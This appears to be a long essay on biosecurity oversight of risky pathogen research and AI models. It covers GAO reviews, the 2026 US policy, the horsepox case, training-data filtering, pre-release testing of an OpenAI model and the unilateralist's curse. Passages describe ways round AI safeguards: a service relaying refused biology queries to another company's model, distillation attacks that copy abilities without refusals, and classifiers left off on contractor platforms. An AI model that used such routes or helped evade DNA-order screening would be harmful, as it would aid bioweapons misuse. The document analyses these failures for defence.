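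GAO could not judge whether the reviewers were competent either, because the department did not disclose who they were. The group's chair said that secrecy protected its members. Department staff had received threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. Officials added that publishing details of a review could expose a scientist's unfunded ideas to competitors. These are good reasons to withhold names and unpublished plans, but much weaker reasons to withhold the members' qualifications or an account of how the group applied its criteria, both of which the NIH publishes for its ordinary grant reviews. The department did post descriptions of the projects that agencies later funded.

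GAO recommended a standard for referrals and more openness about the reviewers and their reasoning. The health department neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the department had not acted on either recommendation by December 2025. The delay was unusual, since federal departments had implemented 49 of the 58 recommendations on pathogen safety that GAO had made over the previous decade.

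GAO's second report also found broad agreement that this research carries risks, but no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The P3CO criteria require the potential benefits to justify the risks, so reviewers had to make that judgment with little settled evidence about the benefits.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House announced a policy to replace the earlier ones. It had two categories, one for dual-use research of concern on a longer list of microbes and one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Institutions and funding agencies would review both, and a department-level panel would also review the second. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that many more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a draft from the year before. The policy still depended on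 federal funding, so it did not cover wholly private research.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long criticised the government's oversight, gave the new policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he found it clearer than the old rules but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the research under review.

In May 2025, as the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement and, in the meantime, a halt to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The NIH suspended such projects in June. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several experts feared that the order's vague wording would also stop low-risk, high-benefit pathogen studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. The suspension was supposed to last until a new policy was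 ready, which took more than a year.

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026. It covers any biological agent, rather than a list of microbes. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread, defeating a vaccine and recreating an extinct agent. The seven outcomes closely resemble the Fink committee's 2004 list.

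Research that might lead to one of these outcomes, but carries no substantial risk of doing so, needs a review before it begins. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either class. If it might, a panel of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps analyse the risks and benefits and write a plan for avoiding the prohibited outcomes. The funding agency then sends the plan to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days.

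Some of these provisions would correct the faults that GAO found in P3CO. The review body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a report each year. The policy also defines a potential outcome as one that scientists with relevant expertise would expect with more than a trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. The experiment with a 30 percent chance of producing a pandemic virus would clearly need review.

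The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work needs no review. If it audits a full quarter at random, any mistaken statement has a one in four chance of being examined. Regular audits could show roughly how many dangerous projects pass unnoticed, whereas journals never learned how many dangerous manuscripts they had missed.

The review also covers publication. The policy's definition of serious harm can include an information hazard, and a project's safety plan may require the scientists to warn a journal before they submit a manuscript. The editor might then have months to arrange something like the custodian that Microsoft used.

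Private research is still mostly exempt. An institution that takes federal money must report its privately funded work of this kind every year, but one that takes none is only encouraged to follow the rules. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a government working group will explore options for private funding.

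Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Federal reviewers may therefore stop an experiment that an AI system's answer suggests, but they do not review the system or the answer. An interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

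*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, describes the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. The American Society for Microbiology, which had defended open publication in 2002, objected that the prohibited categories were so broad that they would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer laboratories and training. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thought that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

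His uncertainty is understandable. Greene and colleagues' experts disagreed widely on questions like whether an experiment "could" have significant negative consequences. The old lists missed dangerous work on unlisted microbes, but two reviewers using them would usually agree on whether a project was covered. The new policy can cover work on any microbe, but reviewers will agree less often about which projects it covers.

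Officials planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026, but institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review arrangements are in place.

### The mousepox result

All these policies rely on reviewers to anticipate a result. In 2001, Australian scientists including Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported an experiment whose outcome had surprised them. They had altered the mousepox virus to make mice infertile, hoping to control mouse plagues. Instead, it killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some the researchers had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and the result raised the possibility that someone could make a human virus that overcame a vaccine. After some hesitation, the group published the result, partly as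 a warning.

The mousepox proposal, which aimed to control pests, would have passed most of the later American reviews. Mousepox was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 and 2014 policies, and P3CO would not have covered it because it poses no pandemic threat to people. The 2026 policy does cover harm to animals, but its reviewers would have considered the proposal only if relevant experts had thought the result more than trivially likely, and the scientists running the experiment had not expected it.

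Two other Australian researchers, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued later in 2001 that the result could have been predicted from published work. If they were right, the failure to predict it had more to do with who was asked than with the limits of foresight. A panel of five at one institution may not include anyone who has read the relevant papers, and a busy reviewer has no strong reason to search for them when a project's purpose is harmless.

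An answer-only AI might be good at reviewing experiments before they are run. The Scientist AI could read every proposal alongside the whole published literature and estimate the chance of each prohibited outcome, and it would have no stake in whether the project went ahead. But a confident forecast that a particular experiment would make a vaccine ineffective reveals much of what the experiment would have shown. The review would then have produced the hazardous answer it was meant to prevent, so the reviewers would have to protect their own files.

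The 2026 policy does cover unexpected results. Scientists whose work may have produced a prohibited outcome must stop immediately and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Stopping prevents further experiments, but the scientists still know what they found. They would have to decide, as the Australians did, whether to publish it, and early review doesn't help with that decision.

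### Choosing what a model learns

Choosing an AI system's training data is the nearest equivalent to reviewing a proposal. A developer that leaves a subject out of the data may not need to block questions about it later. This would be a stronger protection than training the model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the model.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). They trained some on the full collection of text and others on a version without documents about biological threats. To filter the text, they searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a classifier to examine those documents more closely. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

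The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that other researchers had tried to make safe after training. That resistance is most valuable for open-weight models, whose developers cannot supervise what people do with the files.

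Wrongly discarding a document also does less harm than wrongly blocking a question. If a filter discards one harmless biology document in ten, the model still trains on the other nine, and many of them will repeat the same facts. When a classifier wrongly blocks a question, the person who asked gets no answer. Developers can therefore filter documents more aggressively than they block questions.

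The main weakness O'Brien and colleagues found was that the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in their context, for instance in a document retrieved by a search tool. An answer-only system with no search tool would receive such information only from a user who already had it. This limits the harm but doesn't remove it, since the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained a good deal from AI even though the facts were public.

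The study also used models far smaller than those that leading companies offer. A more capable model might work out some of the removed material from the chemistry, medicine and general biology left in its training data. The Scientist AI is meant to do this kind of reasoning. A filter can remove text about recognised dangers, but not a discovery that nobody has made yet. The mousepox result would not have been in any training data before 2001, although Müllbacher and Lobigs thought the evidence for it was already available.

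Some developers of biological models have filtered their data too. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its collaborators released in 2025, learned from DNA rather than text. Its developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and kept those that infect bacteria. As intended, the model performed poorly on the excluded viruses. But Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release biological models without even basic safety assessments. The researchers were especially worried about training on data that link a virus's genes to how it behaves.

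Such data are also useful to defenders. A model trained without data on dangerous flu viruses cannot help health officials recognise a new one, and a vaccine designer needs to know how a virus evades the immune system. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not damage unrelated abilities, but that does not reassure virologists, whose work is related to the filtered material. If the filter removes the evidence that would decide between two theories, a Scientist AI should give them similar weight and report that it is unsure. Neither a hostile user nor a vaccine designer would learn much from that answer.

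For this reason, several proposals would restrict access to the data instead of excluding them from every model. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that recommends protecting some biological datasets and tools. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, said drug companies already keep much of their data private, and she was more concerned about open collections from universities and research institutes. She suggested large public projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiered access so that legitimate scientists could use the parts most open to misuse. A developer could then train a public model on the open tiers and a model for vetted users on all the tiers.

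Data tiers have the same problems as restricted access to answers, including the disadvantage to small laboratories and poorer countries. Owens also notes the objection that limits on public data could slow science. Biologists have shared genetic data freely for decades, partly because rapid sharing helps during outbreaks, and nobody can recall the copies people already have. Tiers therefore suit data that doesn't exist yet, which may be why Guerra pairs them with new projects. A committee could assign the tier when it funds the work, much as reviewers now decide about experiments, and would have the same difficulty predicting which results will be dangerous.

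### Testing a model before release

Developers cannot be sure what a model has learned until they test it, no matter what they leave out of the training data. A test before release comes later than a review of a research proposal. By then the model already exists, like the altered mousepox virus, but the public cannot yet ask it questions.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of such a test. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November. SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published a summary with the full technical report on 2 December.

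The versions SecureBio tested used the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Another had its biology classifiers switched off, so that only the model's training could make it refuse. OpenAI also provided an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. This let the testers measure separately what the model could answer, what its training led it to refuse, and what the classifiers would block.

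With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on a difficult virology test, compared with about 22 percent for human experts. It was not a clear advance on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It scored roughly three points higher on the virology test and slightly higher on one other knowledge test, but lower on two others. These scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user could get.

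The more important finding came from a SecureBio test that measures whether a model will help somebody get past the checks that companies run on DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even without classifiers. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent with its classifiers off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which provided an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

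Even without the correction, the classifiers would therefore have blocked ordinary users, at least for the requests in the test. But SecureBio points out that classifiers can fail and that a company may switch them off for trusted users. OpenAI relies on vetting in much this way for its specialist biology model, so the missing refusals would have mattered most if an account had been stolen or wrongly approved. OpenAI made the correction within weeks and before release, much faster than in the botulinum case. But a perfect score on the same test does not show how the updated model would respond to different requests. Testing it on new questions would give better evidence of whether OpenAI had fixed the general problem.

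OpenAI used another approach to look for dangers that no prepared test covers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of the model without safeguards. They used simple, open-ended prompts like those a person without specialist knowledge might use when looking for ideas. They worked under tight security and shared no details outside the testing group, because publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. OpenAI did publish their overall verdict that the model struggled to combine known biology into new threats.

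This exercise comes closer than a fixed test to assessing what a model might discover. But two people can explore only a small part of what a model might say, and no outsider can check their judgement. It was also a pilot, and a reassuring verdict from it deserves modest weight. Still, OpenAI was sensible to publish the conclusion readers needed while withholding the hazardous content.

### Independence, openness and the power to stop

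GAO judged P3CO by five features of effective oversight: the ability to carry out reviews, transparency, technical expertise, independence, and the authority to enforce decisions. These features are also useful for judging SecureBio's work.

SecureBio had better evidence than the P3CO reviewers because it could query the finished model, with and without its protections, while they had to predict from a written proposal what an experiment might produce. Its review was also far more open. The public knows which organisation did the testing, what it measured, what it found wrong and how OpenAI responded. SecureBio's full report includes its methods and limitations and compares the assessment with a published standard for independent testing. The P3CO group kept its membership secret, and outsiders could not tell how it applied its criteria.

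The comparison makes AI testing look a little better than it should, because a public report on a benchmark reveals less than a public report on a scientist's unfunded idea. The benchmark report also came two weeks after the model's release, so it could inform people already using the model but not the decision to release it. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report for a model that can answer questions across the whole of biology, while the new federal review body has a target of 90 days for one research project.

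The two arrangements limit reviewers' independence in different ways. SecureBio is separate from OpenAI and kept control over its methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. But SecureBio could test only the versions that OpenAI chose to supply, for as long as OpenAI allowed, and an AI company in the United States can decide not to invite a tester at all. The P3CO reviewers worked for the same department as the agencies whose projects they assessed, but those agencies had a duty to refer qualifying proposals, even if nobody had defined that duty well.

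After Anthropic disclosed its five cases in September 2026, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company for finding and publishing them but added that "those efforts were voluntary", Gounder reports. Inglesby said that no US policy requires developers to have either general or biological models assessed for national security risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, is one possible reviewer, but at the time companies consulted federal officials only voluntarily.

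A voluntary system can work well while companies want it to. OpenAI invited SecureBio, received an unwelcome result and corrected the fault. The P3CO group's advice was not binding either, but the two systems differ when someone refuses to cooperate. An agency that accepted the advice could withhold a scientist's grant, and under the 2026 policy an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A company that skips outside testing, or releases a model four days after a bad report, risks only damage to its reputation, and that depends on somebody being free to publish the report.

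## Many outlets: when one refusal does not hold

The fifth premise is that a restriction holds because nobody else supplies the answer. A single developer has less control over this premise than over any of the other four. When OpenAI restored the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, it changed only its own model. Similarly, when a journal rejects a paper, its authors can send it elsewhere.

### The most optimistic party decides

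*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when several well-meaning parties can each release something without the others' consent. Each party estimates, with some error, whether release would do more good than harm. If release would in fact be harmful, most of them will probably see that and hold back. But one party that overestimates the benefits is enough for the release to happen, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate rather than the average. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

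One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They knew publication might help other countries build the bomb, but judged that the benefits were greater.

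The chance of a mistaken release follows from the chance that each party makes a mistake. Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each of n outlets has a probability p of misjudging it and publishing anyway. Each outlet refuses with probability 1 − p. If the outlets judge independently, all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^n, and in every other case the finding gets out:

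chance of release = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each outlet independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a request, the chance that at least one releases the answer is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent, with five outlets and 65 percent with ten. The table shows this chance for other numbers of outlets and error rates.

| Chance that each outlet misjudges | 2 outlets | 5 outlets | 10 outlets | 20 outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
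| 10 percent | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 5 percent | 10% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1 percent | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Ten outlets that each err 5 percent of the time are about as likely to release the finding as five that err 10 percent of the time. To keep the overall chance at 10 percent, ten outlets could each err only about once in a hundred decisions. That is unrealistic given how much Greene and colleagues' experts disagreed about borderline projects.

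Outlets are rarely independent, however. If ten editors consult the same specialist or rely on the same mistaken paper, they will tend to make the same mistake. If they always agree, the chance of release stays at 10 percent no matter how many there are. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), notes in a footnote that real parties are likely to share some of their information. For ten such outlets, the chance of release should therefore lie between 10 and 65 percent.

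Authors can raise the chance of publication further by sending their work to the outlets most likely to accept it. An outlet that reviews nothing has an error rate of 100 percent. If even one of the ten outlets is like that, the care taken by the other nine doesn't affect whether the finding gets out.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, and suggested several ways to do this. The parties could share their evidence, although discussing a hazardous finding might itself leak it. A party could also consider that its decision matters only if everyone else has refused, which suggests that it may be too optimistic. In one version of their model, a party that is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever it expects any benefit, but one of four parties should go ahead only if the expected benefit is at least as large as a typical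 error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* makes the related point that the curse is not a flaw of collective action that affects every kind of agent.

Few people can make that calculation in practice, so the simplest remedy is for each party to defer to the group by following a law, an institution or a majority vote, even when it disagrees. If five independent outlets each have a 10 percent error rate and decide separately, the chance that at least one makes a mistaken release is 41 percent. If they decide by majority, at least three have to be wrong at once, and the chance falls to less than 1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the journals' 2003 agreement to screen papers for security risks may have helped in this way.

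Bostrom and colleagues also note, as an objection to their own proposal, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as the stronger half of the argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons. The objection is most persuasive when others can correct the maverick's mistake later, and much less so for instructions that could help someone cause a pandemic.

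### Horsepox

The best-known test of this in biology began at the University of Alberta in Canada, where the virologists David Evans and Ryan Noyce made a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not a significant disease in people and nobody had found it in nature for decades, but it is related to smallpox, which health workers had eradicated by 1980. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, funded the work to develop a new smallpox vaccine.

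In July 2017 news reports revealed the project and said that *Science* and *Nature Communications* had both rejected the paper. An editor at *Science* had reportedly told the researchers that it offered too little new biological knowledge to justify the administrative burden of handling it as dual-use research of concern. That reason fell short of a refusal on security grounds, and another editor could easily have taken it to mean that the paper wasn't novel enough. Several critics then wrote to journals asking them not to publish the paper, according to MIT Media Lab's *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw*. *PLOS ONE* published it on 19 January 2018.

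Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes the publisher's explanation of how it reviewed the horsepox study before publishing it. According to the publisher, a committee of its editors and outside experts considered whether the study might help somebody make smallpox. The committee concluded that the study used known methods and gave no new information that would specifically enable this. It unanimously supported publication, mainly because the work might lead to better vaccines.

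Critics disputed both halves of that judgement. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. He wanted scientists to adopt a new norm of more openness and stronger oversight for experiments that raise the risk of a pandemic. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for basing the vaccine on horsepox was weak and the business case weaker. NTI's *Risky Business* criticised the lack of a clear or routine process for weighing the risks before publication, even though the investigators had pointed out the dual-use potential of their work.

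Evans's defence was that "we haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field", as CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* reports. But in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accepted that the work was dual-use research of concern because of what it implied about smallpox. They thought it showed that locking up the remaining stocks of a virus no longer guarantees that nobody else can obtain it. Wimmer had given the same warning about polio in 2002.

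Their reply appeared in a series that *PLOS Pathogens* arranged in October 2018. Coyne (2018) introduced the series in *Horsepox* as a set of differing views from the authors, two critics and Volker Thiel, the academic editor who had handled the paper. One of the critics, Esvelt, agreed that making the virus had been physically harmless and accepted that the benefits might have justified disclosure.

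DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) took a middle position in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, using the case to examine how hard it is to forecast either the risks or the benefits of a discovery. In the corrected wording of their *Erratum for DiEuliis and Gronvall* (2018), they thought publication might help only experienced actors, since much of the information was already in print. That is only partly reassuring, because experienced people are the most able to act on answers, and the evidence that answers add little is strongest for novices.

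The horsepox paper is an imperfect example of the unilateralist's curse. The formula gives the chance of releasing something that ought to stay private, and informed people still disagree about whether this paper should have stayed private. It also isn't clear that the first two journals refused it because of the danger. But the case does show that a rejection achieves little by itself. Journals treat submissions as confidential, so an editor may not know who has already refused a paper or why, and the committee's unanimous view came from a single outlet.

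Tonix had announced a vaccine based on horsepox in March 2017, ten months before the paper appeared, so no journal could have kept the central fact secret. In Bostrom's terms, the idea hazard was already public, and the editors controlled only the data hazard.

The first release also seems to have made the next one easier. Koblentz points out in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone reacted when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Once one outlet has published, later ones can more truthfully say that they are adding little.

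### Public before anyone has reviewed it

Evans at least had to persuade an editor. Many biologists now post a preprint, a complete draft of a paper, on a public server before or while a journal considers it. The main server for biology, bioRxiv, screens submissions for biosecurity risks, but the check usually takes a few days and is much less thorough than peer review.

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a coronavirus they had made by combining features of two variants, to understand why Omicron caused milder disease. Within days newspapers were describing a deadly new strain. The university replied that the virus had killed fewer mice than the original strain. An official at the NIH's infectious disease institute, which had funded some of the laboratory's work, told reporters that the team's grant applications and progress reports had not made these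 experiments clear. The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself, and that its safety committee and the city's health agency had approved them.

*Nature* published the study in January 2023. The draft had been public for three months by then, so the journal could still correct the study, improve it or decline to endorse it, but rejecting it would not have kept the information from anyone. The funder was in the same position. It might have wanted to discuss the work in advance, which was the aim of US oversight policy for this kind of research, but it was asking questions after the draft was already public.

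A government can try to act earlier by controlling the manuscript rather than the outlet. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that sending his bird flu paper to *Science* would count as exporting sensitive technology under European Union rules and required a licence. Fouchier and his employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, objected that the rules exempt basic research. He applied under protest in April and received the licence within days. The medical centre challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013, when the judges interpreted the exemption narrowly. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether such papers need a licence.

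An export licence deals with the curse more directly than an agreement among journals could, because a single decision is made before any journal sees the paper, however many foreign journals might take it. The drawback is that a single official can also be wrong or slow, and every virologist who emails a colleague abroad might need permission. A licence also binds only the authors in one country. The rules did not cover Kawaoka's paper, which came from laboratories in the United States and Japan. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw that if each nation defers only to its own laws, the nation with the most favourable view of a project is the one most likely to allow it.

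### Other models

An AI developer faces the same problem, but with more outlets and less warning. Several companies offer capable models with different safeguards. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the service that had relayed the blocked request sent refused questions to another company's model.

A lenient AI system does less damage than a lenient journal, provided that the system's developer notices and corrects the weakness. Once a journal publishes a hazardous paper, everybody can read it, but an AI system's answer to a dangerous question goes to one person, and the next person has to find a lenient system too.

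That condition fails for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer can't correct, monitor or withdraw their copies. If tests later show that the model can give hazardous answers, the developer can fix only the next version. Releasing such a model is therefore much more like printing a paper than answering a question, and it makes available every answer the model can give, including ones nobody has thought to test.

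One company's caution can also fail when someone copies its model. In a distillation attack, somebody collects a model's answers on a large scale, without permission, and trains a new model on them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) explains the worry that the copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Refusals offer some protection, since the collected answers can't include any the original refused to give. But the copy may still acquire enough general skill in biology to work out an answer itself.

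### A channel nobody was checking

The second outlet can also belong to the same developer. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In May 2025 the company introduced classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers to help improve the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

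Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers had nothing to examine. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

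Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, 378 came from exercises in which people tested the safeguards, and 62 came from neither.

The result is fairly reassuring about these contractors, who mostly had ordinary work to do and had not signed up to get round a filter, but less reassuring as a test of the safeguards. The search could find only text that looked dangerous, and in Anthropic's own investigations the text seldom showed what a person intended. As thezvi reads the report, Anthropic worried mainly that a mistake this large suggested there might be similar ones, though it still rated the biological risk as low but not negligible. He adds that such mistakes tend to go unnoticed for a long time.

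The formula for the curse also applies when nobody misjudges the value of an answer. A large company may offer the same model through its own website, a programming interface, cloud partners, contractors and internal tools. If each of ten channels had an independent 1 percent chance of running without its safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be almost 10 percent. Outsiders who count the company as one careful outlet would undercount its outlets, as would the company itself if it tested its classifiers only on the channel the public uses.

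### What a leaky refusal is worth

Taken literally, the fifth premise is usually false, because somebody else often can supply the answer, or soon will. Refusing can still be useful, because it can make a hostile person spend more time and effort, and it can leave a record.

In the earlier example, a classifier stopped 9.5 dangerous questions and prevented 190 expected deaths, on the assumption that nobody could get the answer elsewhere. If six in ten of the people refused find it elsewhere, the classifier prevents 76 expected deaths instead. It also made about 10,000 wrongful refusals, and its benefit would disappear if one in 130 of those caused a death, compared with one in 53 when there was no other source. But honest people can also go elsewhere, which reduces the harm from wrongful refusals.

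Which people a refusal deters matters more than how many. Suppose it deters 40 of the 100 hostile novices in the earlier example and neither of the two hostile experts. The novices and the experts each accounted for half of the 0.04 expected disasters, so that number falls by only a fifth, to 0.032. Refusals probably do work roughly this way, since people with more skill and determination are more likely to know where else to look and to recognise a good answer.

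Delay has additional value if defenders use it. If no widely available system gives a particular answer for a year, officials can use that time to stock a treatment or improve the screening of DNA orders. If nobody prepares, most of the harm still happens later, though anyone who would have been hurt during that year is spared.

The most valuable part of a refusal may be the record it leaves. In the chikungunya case, also reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the block did not stop the research, but it gave investigators a reason to look into the service behind the request. If the model had answered, the same text might have sat in a log with nothing to draw attention to it.

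Two incidents involving contractors show why logging matters. In the larger one, the company had to search every conversation afterwards because the logging had been off. thezvi also describes a much smaller one, in which a few contractors gained unrestricted access to an advanced model, and Anthropic could review the logs and conclude that the risk was low. A person who uses an open-weight model on a private computer from the start leaves no such record with anyone.

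### Shared rules

If several outlets can release the same thing, the obvious response is for them to agree on what to withhold. The journals tried this in 2003. Editors from competing publications signed an agreement that required little of them and gave a worried editor a respectable reason to ask for advice. But it set no common threshold and gave journals no way to learn what others had refused. Most journals never adopted a written policy, and an author who disliked one journal's decision could submit to one of those or post a preprint.

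AI developers are in some ways better placed than journals. There are far fewer leading companies, and they have records of who asked for what. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and hopes its findings will help other developers recognise similar patterns. Several leading companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. A developer that receives a warning can act on it the same day, whereas an editor who learned of an earlier rejection would have to begin a new review.

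The companies' commitments, like the journals', are mostly voluntary, though. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists misuse testing, consultation with outside experts, and evaluations by bodies including the UK AI Security Institute and METR. A company that has made no such commitments isn't bound by them, and it has more to gain from leniency than a journal does. A journal that accepts a paper others have refused gets one more paper and may get some bad publicity. A developer known for refusing less could attract many honest customers who are tired of having harmless requests refused, and hostile customers would come with them. Competition law may also make companies cautious about agreeing on whom to refuse.

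A shared rule can also block too much. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block something good. Suppose ten developers keep a common list of blocked subjects, and any of them can add to it. If each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a useful subject too dangerous, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will add it, and doctors and vaccine researchers will lose access to it from all ten at once. Under today's uneven rules, they can try another company.

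Requiring a majority vote to list a subject would make both kinds of mistake much rarer, as long as the developers don't all rely on the same few advisers. They would also need somewhere safe to keep the list, because a record of subjects that every company considers too dangerous to discuss would be an attention hazard. An independent custodian like the one that holds Microsoft's data could keep the list and count the votes, but it would have no power over a developer that didn't join.
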